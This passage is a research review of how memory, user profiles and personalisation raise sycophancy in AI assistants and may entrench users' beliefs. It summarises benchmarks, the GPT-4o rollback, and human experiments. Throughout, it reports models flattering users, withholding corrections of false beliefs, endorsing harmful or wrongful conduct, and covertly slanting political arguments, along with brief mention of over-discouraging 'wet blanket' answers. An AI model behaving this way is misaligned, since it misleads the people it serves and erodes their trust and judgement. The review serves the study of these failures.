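This argument applies only if the user's message doesn't already reveal their opinion. If the tea drinker asks, "Is it safe to boil water twice?", a stored memory of her belief gives the model an opinion to agree with. If she writes, "I never boil water twice because it's poisonous," the message itself supplies that opinion, so any extra agreement that personal context produces must have another cause.

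### Neutral questions

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with neutral questions. In one task, the user makes a personal remark that points towards a wrong answer, then asks a factual question in a later conversation without repeating the remark. For instance, a user might say how much they like a certain city and later ask for the country's capital, which is a different city.

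Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3 per cent of these questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61.7 per cent with the whole earlier conversation in the prompt, and to between 56.3 and 63.4 per cent with seven memory systems. The share of answers that followed the misleading remark rose from 18.7 per cent to between 32.0 and 42.7. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, dropped from 49.1 per cent correct to between 26.0 and 36.0 with the memory systems.

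These effects are large, and they occur on questions with a single right answer. They could come from deference to the user, or from a tendency to be misled by any wrong hint in the prompt, whoever supplied it. Attributing the same remark to a stranger would distinguish the two explanations.

Jain and colleagues collected real chats from 38 students at American colleges, who sent their everyday text requests to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student made 90 requests on average, producing about 34,000 tokens of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini then explained one possible US government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. For each topic, the student saw one explanation written with their chat history and one written without it, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own politics.

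The history alone made no significant difference. The average change was +0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.44) and −0.04 for GPT 4.1 Mini (p = 0.78). The effect depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. Each model also wrote a description of the student's views, which the student rated from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. For each extra point of accuracy, explanations were on average 0.20 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.12 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini.

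This is the pattern the argument predicts, but the argument's first premise often fails. Claude understood the politics of only 45 per cent of the students somewhat accurately, against 71 per cent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Questions about statistics homework and recipes may reveal little about how a person votes.

There are two reasons for caution about the link with accuracy. First, the published regression includes the accuracy rating only for explanations written with the history, so it doesn't adjust for students who give everything high marks. These students would rate both the model's guess and its explanations highly, which would produce a link even if the model had mirrored nobody. Second, a request to explain "one policy" has no neutral answer. A model that picks a policy the student likes has mirrored the student, but people could disagree about whether the mirroring is excessive.

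### When the user has already taken a side

To measure agreement sycophancy, Jain and colleagues took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite the posts as general situations that any student might face, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

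Five models answered with no context, with a student's chats, and with a memory profile (a language model's summary of those chats).

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
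| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Jain and colleagues report these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points. With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore went from 30 per cent to about 75 per cent.

The conflicts were other people's, so the profiles can't have told the models much about what the students thought of them. How well a model understood a student's personality also made no significant difference. Some models became more agreeable after reading unrelated synthetic conversations with no information about the user. The rise was 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, at least half of the rise with the students' real chats. For these models, some of the effect of "personal" context evidently comes from having any context at all.

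Unlike the raw chats, the memory profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, the 45-point rise partly reflects how Gemini responds to the instruction.

The published changes are not simple averages either. They are values of β₁ in the regression

y = β₁ · context + β₂ · context · understanding + β₃ · context · man + β₄ · context · liberal + β₅ · context · man · liberal + scenario + ε,

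where *y* is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 otherwise. Because of the other terms, β₁ describes the change for somebody who is neither a man nor a liberal, and whose personality the model has no understanding of. Only 8 of the 38 students were neither men nor liberals. None of the other terms was significant, so the average change is probably similar, but it could differ by some points.

Ten scenarios is also a small sample, and Reddit users gave their verdicts on the original posts, which contained details that the rewritten versions left out. Llama 4 Scout produced gibberish with 38 per cent of the students' chat histories, so its 25-point rise is based only on the others.

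### SycoDrift: whose profile, and where it goes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a much larger test, SycoDrift, with 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement from a model. Each message is written for one of 953 invented people from PersonaMem-v2. The messages vary in subject, persuasive tactic (such as flattery or hostility), what is at stake and how open the user seems to disagreement. Each message contains a claim, so the model receives the user's position in every condition.

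Fourteen models answered the messages under 13 conditions, which combined a one-paragraph profile of the user with various conversations of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows how the share of inappropriate agreement changed, in percentage points, compared with the message alone.

| Context before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| Somebody else's profile | +0.35 |
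| Science, mathematics and coding text | −1.45 |
| The user's own earlier conversation | +1.70 |
| Somebody else's earlier conversation | +2.2 |
| The user's own profile, then science text | +2.42 |
| The user's own profile, then their own conversation | +3.53 |

The user's own profile raised the average rate from about 21.6 to 28.5 per cent. All 14 models became more sycophantic, with rises ranging from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some models with the smallest rises also changed in tone. Those that rarely agreed inappropriately often moved from a soft challenge to a neutral answer, which shows up on the seven-step scale but not in the main measure.

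The control conditions show that neither a profile nor a long prompt is enough on its own to cause the rise in sycophancy. Another person's profile made no significant difference, and the science text slightly reduced sycophancy. But the control with another person's profile has a weakness, because the messages were written to fit their users and a stranger's profile may be irrelevant to the message or even contradict it. A nurse's profile, unlike a farmer's, makes a nurse's claim about medicine sound more credible. Testing profiles of other people with similar jobs and interests would show whether it matters that the profile is the user's own.

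Earlier conversations had a different effect from profiles. Somebody else's conversation raised sycophancy slightly more than the user's own, so the increase can't have come from matching the user's opinions in those conversations. A mixture with only about 10 per cent personal conversation raised it by 2.4 points, as much as one made up entirely of personal conversation. Perhaps a model picks up an agreeable manner from friendly personal chat and keeps it in the next answer.

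The profile had less influence when other text separated it from the message. It added 6.97 points when it came directly before the message, 3.87 when the science text came in between and 1.82 when the user's own conversation did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that distance may weaken the profile's effect or that the conversation may make the profile redundant. The science text contains nothing about the user, so redundancy can't explain the drop there, and distance or the volume of text probably matters. Redundancy may account for the further drop with the user's own conversation.

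The choice of model mattered far more than whether it had a profile. Without any personal context, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent across models. The user's manner also had a larger effect than the profile. Models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14.0 per cent from users who invited disagreement. The profile's effect was no smaller when the stakes were high (6.99 points) than when they were medium (6.94 points).

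The profile raised sycophancy most on claims about the nature of AI, such as whether the assistant has feelings for the user, where the rate rose from 18.9 to 30.5 per cent. On factual claims, it rose from 16.6 to 21.7 per cent.

Using invented people probably makes these effects larger than in ordinary use, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge. The invented people's preferences are clearer than those of real users, and the messages were written to be relevant to them. But each test is a single answer, so it would miss any sycophancy that builds up over a conversation.

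### Where the readiness to agree comes from

The second premise is that models tend to match the user's views. This tendency must come largely from training, because Jain and colleagues found sycophantic advice in 30 to 73 per cent of answers before the models had any context. A common explanation is that human raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three datasets of people's choices between answers. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

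| Data set | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is legitimate. On valid factual claims, where a good answer should agree, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena's voters also preferred the more agreeable answer on invalid claims about morals or relationships, by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The preference evidently depends heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge. The study didn't train models on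 these choices, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy such training would produce.

A second possible source of sycophancy is the automated judge that scores answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy, but some of the guides rewarded it. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

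The researchers then used these guides to train Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion weights. The model wrote several answers to each request, the judge scored them, and training made the answers with above-average scores more probable. For each of 20 qualities, they trained one copy of the model with a guide that rewarded the quality and another with a guide that rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained towards the qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained towards the opposites and 37.9 per cent for a copy trained with a neutral guide. The gap between the paired copies grew steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

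All 20 pairs differed in the expected direction, but the researchers had chosen these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant scoring guide can teach a model to be sycophantic, but not how often this happens at AI companies.

Even if these explanations, rather than personal context, account for why assistants are sycophantic in general, personal context could still explain why their sycophancy changes when a profile is added. Training may create the tendency, and a profile may then bring it out.

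### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found it very sycophantic. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of a model update mainly to training. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it had no evidence of a broad increase.

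OpenAI's account is weak evidence either way about memory. OpenAI published it four days after beginning the rollback, described it as an early assessment and gave no figures for memory. The checks a model had to pass before release also didn't include a test for sycophancy. The ordinary tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The later experiments are better evidence about memory because they compare the same model with and without it.

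OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training and ChatGPT's system prompt.

Developers' assessments of newer models now cover sycophancy. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026, as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This comparison does not test the effect of adding a user's memories, and a model that is less sycophantic overall could still become more sycophantic when given a user's profile. The 14 models in the SycoDrift experiment include none of the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so its figures may not apply to the assistants people use now.

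### Why the measured effects differ so much

When models were given a user profile, their average scores on PRISK, the test from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, fell by 56 points out of 100, while inappropriate agreement on SycoDrift rose by 7 points. The change on PRISK was larger mainly because its judge compares the personalised answer with a general one and penalises any drift towards the user's preference.

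Suppose the tea drinker's profile mentions her fear of twice-boiled water. She asks whether boiling water twice is safe, and the assistant replies that it is, but that she may still prefer fresh water for the taste. This answer would lose marks on PRISK because it leans towards her preference, but it would not be sycophantic under SycoDrift's rule because it corrects her false belief. Many of PRISK's questions, such as a request to evaluate Hegel, involve no false belief, so an answer can drift a long way without breaking SycoDrift's rule.

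The highest failure rates come from a third benchmark, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models on 200 requests for an objective answer, each accompanied by memories of the user's beliefs or identity. The median failure rate was 97.8 per cent. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 87.5 per cent.

Two features of the design push these rates up. A search algorithm looked for combinations of memories and requests that made other models fail, and the benchmark contains the most successful ones. Each model also answered every item three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. If the three answers were independent, a model that failed on 72 per cent of single answers would fail on 97.8 per cent of the items, since 1 − 0.28³ = 0.978. Switching the memories off reduced failures substantially, so they do contribute. Human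 raters ranked eight of the models in much the same order as the automated judge, so the ranking is more informative than the rates.

| Test | What counts as sycophantic | Personal context | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISK | Any drift towards the user's preference | Profile that states the preference | Average score falls by 56 points |
| Jain and colleagues, advice | No hint that the user did anything wrong | Summary of two weeks of real chats | From no significant change to +45 points |
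| Jain and colleagues, politics | Explanation closer to the user's views | Two weeks of real chats | Up to +0.40 on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| MemSyco-Bench, facts | Answer follows a misleading memory | Earlier conversation or retrieved memories | +13 to +24 points (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| SycoDrift | No challenge to a claim that warrants one | One-paragraph profile | +7 points on average |
| PersistBench | At least one bad answer out of three | 4 to 16 memories | Median failure rate of 97.8% |

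How plainly the context states the user's opinion also matters. PRISK's profiles state a preference on the subject of the question, whereas the models in the political test had to infer one from two weeks of chats. Even with a very accurate guess, the models' explanations moved only 0.24 to 0.40 points towards the student's view, or 8 to 13 per cent of the scale's range.

Differences between models can't fully explain why results differ between the advice test and SycoDrift, because both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its sycophancy rose by 45 points with a memory profile in the advice test, but no model's rose by more than 21.4 points in SycoDrift. The advice test's instruction to personalise may account for much of the difference, and so may its 75-word limit on answers, which left little room for an objection after some sympathy.

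SycoDrift and the factual questions in MemSyco-Bench are therefore better evidence of whether memory makes an assistant withhold corrections. PRISK is more relevant to whether an assistant gives balanced answers to questions of opinion. None of these tests estimates how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because they all use requests chosen to reveal it.

### Withholding the profile

The most direct remedy is to leave the user's profile out of the prompt when a request calls for an objective answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend considering this when the model should correct a factual error or has good reason to disagree with the user, but it is hard to decide which requests those are.

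Pulipaka and colleagues tried two ways of filtering memories. The first added a memory to the prompt only if its cosine similarity to the request reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 per cent. But failures on requests that needed a memory rose from 20 to 97 per cent, so this was close to switching memory off. The second used a language model to choose which memories to pass on. It kept most of the useful ones, and failures on requests that needed a memory rose only from 19 to 27 per cent, but sycophancy hardly changed.

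The language model's filter probably failed because the harmful memories, like the preferences in *PairPref*, were relevant to the request. Better retrieval wouldn't help much either, because with three of the memory systems that Xiang and colleagues tested, 61 to 62 per cent of errors came after the system had retrieved the information the model needed.

A more promising filter would consider the type of memory. "Believes twice-boiled water is poisonous" should not influence a factual answer, whereas "has kidney disease" might need to. The best prompt in the PersistBench experiments partly took this approach, telling the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs or preferences as facts. An automatic method had developed the prompt from examples of the models' failures. It balanced avoiding sycophancy with using helpful memories better than a prompt that discouraged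 nearly all use of memory.

A general warning is less effective. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memories only when appropriate. With the whole conversation in the prompt, accuracy rose by 31.6 points on questions where memory conflicted with evidence, but it fell by 13 to 21 points on requests where the model should have used the memory. Averaged over all tasks, three memory systems did slightly worse with the warning.

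Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered scores by an average of 10 to 28 points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question reinforces answers shaped by memory. However, some of the largest losses came on requests where memory should shape the answer, so the models may have abandoned whatever they had just written. Earlier studies reviewed by Jain and colleagues found that models often give up correct answers when a user asks this question.

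### Moving the profile

SycoDrift suggests that an operator could also reduce sycophancy by placing the profile further from the user's message. This distance grows anyway in a long conversation, because the profile usually stays at the start of the prompt. In a new conversation, the operator would have to add thousands of tokens of filler, which would be expensive.

Distance may also weaken the profile's useful effects. The SycoDrift experiment didn't measure whether the models' answers still reflected an allergy or a preferred style after 32,000 tokens. Until an experiment measures both sycophancy and these useful effects, a lower rate of sycophancy could just mean that the profile has less influence on the answers overall.

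Jain and colleagues also propose comparing each personalised answer with the one the model gives without context. If the personalised answer is much more favourable to the user, the model could add another perspective. Generating both answers would roughly double the computation, and a difference is not necessarily a fault, since the profile might contain a good reason for it. Their other suggestions are to show users which memories influenced an answer and to let them turn personalisation down.

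### Training against it

Training could reduce models' underlying tendency to agree too much, so that a user's profile is less likely to trigger it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for the kinds of claim on which raters reward unwarranted agreement, and reweighting the data before training. They also recommend checking automated judges' scoring guides for instructions that reward deference. They cite Wei and colleagues (2024), who reduced models' tendency to follow a user's stated opinion by fine-tuning them on synthetic examples. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest penalising models during training when memories influence them inappropriately.

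None of these studies trained a model to resist a misleading memory while still using a helpful one. Such training would need paired cases, one where the user's belief is wrong and one where it is right. Without the cases where the user is right, a model could learn to contradict everybody. It would still score well on SycoDrift's main measure, which counts inappropriate agreement but not disagreement with a user who is right.

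## Bias reinforcement: does personalisation entrench what a user already believes?

Suppose a farmer has told her assistant that she opposes a wind farm planned near her village, and then asks it to summarise the evidence on wind farms. The assistant might open with noise and bird deaths because it remembers her opinion. It might do the same for a farmer who has never mentioned the subject, because it associates farmers with opposition to wind farms. After a year of such summaries, the first farmer might be surer of her opinion than she would otherwise have been.

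The term "echo chamber" often covers three separate claims: that answers lean towards the user's existing view, that the model applies stereotypes about the user's group, and that the user's own beliefs harden. Researchers can detect the first two by examining a model's output, but only experiments on people can detect the third. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an answer based on the stereotype that farmers oppose wind farms would push against the opinion of a farmer who favours one because she expects rent from the turbines.

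### Answers that lean towards the user

The evidence that models slant answers towards a user's views is fairly strong. For example, Jain and colleagues found that when models could infer a student's politics, the models' explanations of policy moved towards them.

Some earlier studies give models a persona, a short description such as "a conservative". Simmons showed that models prompted with a liberal or conservative persona reproduce the moral biases associated with that group, and called this moral mimicry. The idea draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that American liberals judge conduct mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also consider loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model that mimics these habits might defend a wind farm to a liberal as protection for future generations and to a conservative as a source of national self-reliance. Kim and colleagues compared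 social and demographic personas and found that political ones changed models' decisions most.

These experiments show that models can imitate how different groups argue. They are weaker evidence of how models advise people in those groups, because a persona prompt may lead the model to write as a conservative would, instead of writing for a conservative reader. A speechwriting assistant should shift its moral vocabulary in this way, but a summary of evidence should give every user the same facts. Wang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. They found that models agree more often with a belief stated in the first person than with one attributed to somebody else, which suggests that models defer to the user and don't simply follow any hint in the prompt.

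Models also side with users about whom they know nothing beyond the current message. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This figure seems to be the average of three results, in percentage points:

- On general requests for advice, models endorsed the user's action 48 points more often than human advisers, whose rate was 39 per cent.
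- On Reddit posts about personal conflicts, models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. The human rate was zero, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong.
- On statements describing harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, models endorsed 47 per cent.

For the general requests and the harmful actions, the rates exclude answers that didn't explicitly take a side. On general advice, the median model took a side in only 885 of 3,027 answers. Models therefore endorse users less often than the headline rates suggest, but they lean towards the user even without a profile.

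### Stereotypes in place of a record

A stated identity can also change which advice a person gets. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* found that profiles narrowed the range of suggestions, partly along lines of age, sex and health. To measure this, the researchers marked an option as wrongly excluded for a person if it would have been useful to them but the model left it out. They then computed

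AER = (rate of wrongful exclusion in a group) − (rate among everybody else),

where AER stands for attribute exclusion rate. They interpret a large value as a sign that the attribute caused the exclusion.

The formula doesn't quite support this interpretation, because each rate is a share of everyone in the group, including people the option wouldn't suit. Suppose consulting would suit eight out of ten retired people and four out of ten students, and in each group the model leaves it out for half of the people it would suit. The rates are 0.4 and 0.2, so AER is 0.2 even though the model treated the groups alike. Calculating each rate as a share of only the people the option would suit would fix this. The attributes are also correlated, because the researchers generated some profiles with rules that keep age consistent with education and job. An apparent effect of age could be an effect of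 job.

In the PersonaMem-v2 results, models did worse on preferences that went against the stereotype of a user's background, which supports the same conclusion without depending on this formula. Stereotyping is likely to be worst for new users, because the model has little other information about them. More history could reduce stereotyping but make slanted answers more likely, since the model would learn what the user really thinks.

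### Searching for what one already believes

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, studied how people look for information on controversial questions. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt cancellation, or federal money for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants used a web search engine, a GPT-4 chatbot or the same chatbot with links to its sources, then wrote a short essay. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of documents.

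The main measure was the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that opposed it. Someone who made three favourable queries and two opposing ones would score 20. The average was 1.5 for web search, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with links. Chatbot users also more strongly preferred a new article that supported their view to one that opposed it. However, their opinions didn't move further in the direction they already leaned, and their essays were no more one-sided than those of web users.

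Queries capture only part of how people select information. Web users also chose among the search results, clicking on an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it. The chatbot may have shifted some of that selection to the query itself.

In a second experiment, 148 new participants used a chatbot that either shared or opposed their view. The system set the chatbot's slant according to each participant's answer in an opening survey, a crude form of personalisation. The slanted chatbots retrieved only documents that were neutral or on the chosen side, and were prompted to favour that side. Sharma and colleagues compared these participants with the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment.

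| Measure | Chatbot shares the user's view | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot opposes the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for the user's side minus queries against it | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Essay sentences for the user's side minus sentences against it | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with an article on the user's side | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Change of opinion towards the user's side (six-point scale) | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 |

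A chatbot that shared the user's view had a large effect on queries, about one standard deviation compared with the neutral chatbot. Some of these queries were probably just replies to the chatbot's offers, such as "Yeah, give me that information please." The effect on opinions was smaller (0.39 standard deviations) and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The neutral group came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between it and the slanted chatbots.

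The participants' ratings of bias are also worrying, because users can't correct for a slant they don't notice. Participants noticed when the chatbot opposed them, but they didn't rate the one that shared their view as significantly more slanted than the neutral one.

### Agreeable advice and the willingness to apologise

Cheng and colleagues also tested how agreeable AI affects people in conflicts with others, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an agreeable or a disapproving model. The table shows the effect of agreeable replies, compared with disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

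| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected these judgements. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 per cent of those who had received agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. This may be partly because agreeable replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often. Participants also trusted the agreeable model 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it.

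These differences don't establish that agreement strengthened anyone's beliefs, because the study had no neutral condition. The agreeable model may have made people surer, the disapproving one less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to construct.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeable model with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the agreeable model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral model. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, the AI groups discussed personal matters with a model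 every other day. Users of the agreeable model were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, though they were more certain than users of a model that challenged them. Intellectual humility was also practically the same in the agreeable and neutral groups (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations).

This suggests that much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving replies. However, the outcomes measured weren't identical, and people's sense of being right about one quarrel may change more easily than their general humility.

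The three-week trial did find changes in how people saw their relationships. Users of the agreeable model preferred advice from friends and family over the AI's by a smaller margin than the neutral group did (a difference of 0.37 points out of 7). They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). The evidence that agreeable AI makes people more inclined to rely on it is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them more convinced of what they already believe.

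In these experiments, the researchers made the model agreeable by design, not by giving it a memory, and Ibrahim and colleagues' system did not retain conversations. The results can still be used for a rough estimate of how personalisation affects users' sense of being right. In SycoDrift, adding a user's profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. If each extra agreeable answer had the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured in live chats, 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, the average rise would be 0.07 × 1.03, or about 0.07 points. Using the 45-percentage-point rise that Jain and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead gives 0.46 points. Both estimates are probably too high, because they assume that the model would otherwise have disapproved of the user's conduct.

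### Political opinions

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a supportive chatbot strengthens people's political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and left them overconfident. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested an AI told either to strengthen or to weaken people's stated views, and found no evidence of strengthening. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days. Perhaps discussing the reasons for a view makes people aware of its weak points, whereas simple affirmation doesn't.

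In the longest experiment on political persuasion, chatbots argued against users' views instead of reinforcing them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. After a month of ordinary use, they changed some people's chatbots to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

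| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500, in percentage points | 1 (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users assigned to it never saw it mentioned. But the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so low exposure doesn't fully explain the result. A passing mention probably has much less effect than a sustained discussion.

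The experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement, because the chatbot always argued against the user. People may more readily accept arguments for what they already believe, but somebody who already strongly supports a policy has little room to move further on a five-point scale. The chatbot also had to bring up the subject, whereas a personalised assistant could slant its answers to questions the user chose to ask. Velez and colleagues didn't vary personalisation, so their results can't show what a memory or profile adds.

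Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. For most people, a slanted assistant would therefore have few opportunities to reinforce their political views.

People whose chatbot argued against them rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. An assistant that agreed with them would probably not put them off in the same way, because people in the other experiments often failed to notice a slant in their favour and preferred agreeable models. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid opposing users, and may have one to reinforce their views.

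*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that political messages tailored to individuals were much more effective than a single generic message. But the study tested attempts to change people's minds. Reinforcement may depend more on tailoring, because an assistant has to know what somebody believes before it can reinforce it.

### Trials with personalisation on and off

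Two longer trials have varied personalisation itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. They randomised whether the model could use a person's earlier chats, and whether the conversations were about personal matters or UK policy. People noticed the memory, rating the model's recall at 83.6 out of 100 with it and 33.0 without it. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional and social health. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend and raised people's impression that AI is conscious by 4.5 points out of 100.

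In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people receive relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. The model used memory of earlier sessions for one group, a profile based on a long survey for a second, and no personal information for a third. Participants' closeness to the model grew at about the same rate in all three groups. In a test of over-reliance, people with personalised models accepted no more impossible suggestions than people without them.

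After the first session, both personalised groups were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to follow the advice than the control group. The memory group's model had no stored memories yet, so personal information can't have caused that group's difference. Akbulut and colleagues suggest it may have come from the instructions to personalise, which were already in the prompt. Jain and colleagues raised the same possibility for the increase in sycophancy they saw with memory profiles.

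Neither trial settles whether personalisation entrenches beliefs. The four-week trial's main results cover people's feelings about the model, their wellbeing and their beliefs about AI, not whether their views on UK policy hardened. None of the five research questions in *Tailored to you* concerned prior beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues also designed their trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, nearly nine times the effect Velez and colleagues found for covert argument.

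A direct test would record participants' opinions on several topics and how certain they are, switch on the assistant's memory for a random half of participants, and measure opinions and certainty again after some months. Participants would need to choose what they discuss with the assistant, because assigned topics would hide how rarely it has a chance to reinforce a belief.

### Setting limits on personalisation

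In 2023, Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale proposed a three-level system for limiting personalisation. Governments would set restrictions that apply to every model and user, such as bans on illegal content. Companies would add rules for their own products, and users could then adapt the model as they like within those limits. The aim is to let assistants reflect their users' values without personalisation overriding safety.

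This is more about who decides which traits a model may adapt to than about which traits those should be. In the farmer's case, a company might let the model adapt to her reading level, preferred length and knowledge of farming, but not let her opinion of wind farms affect a summary of the evidence. Such a rule would do more to prevent slanted answers than to prevent stereotyping, because the model needs to know that she is a farmer to give her useful advice, and it can still guess her politics from that.

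One objection is that limits of this kind are paternalistic. Adults choose newspapers and friends that share their outlook, and some will want an assistant that does too. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging model, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. A company that refuses to offer such a model puts its own judgement above theirs. Its default model also reflects values, because somebody chose the people and rules that shaped it.

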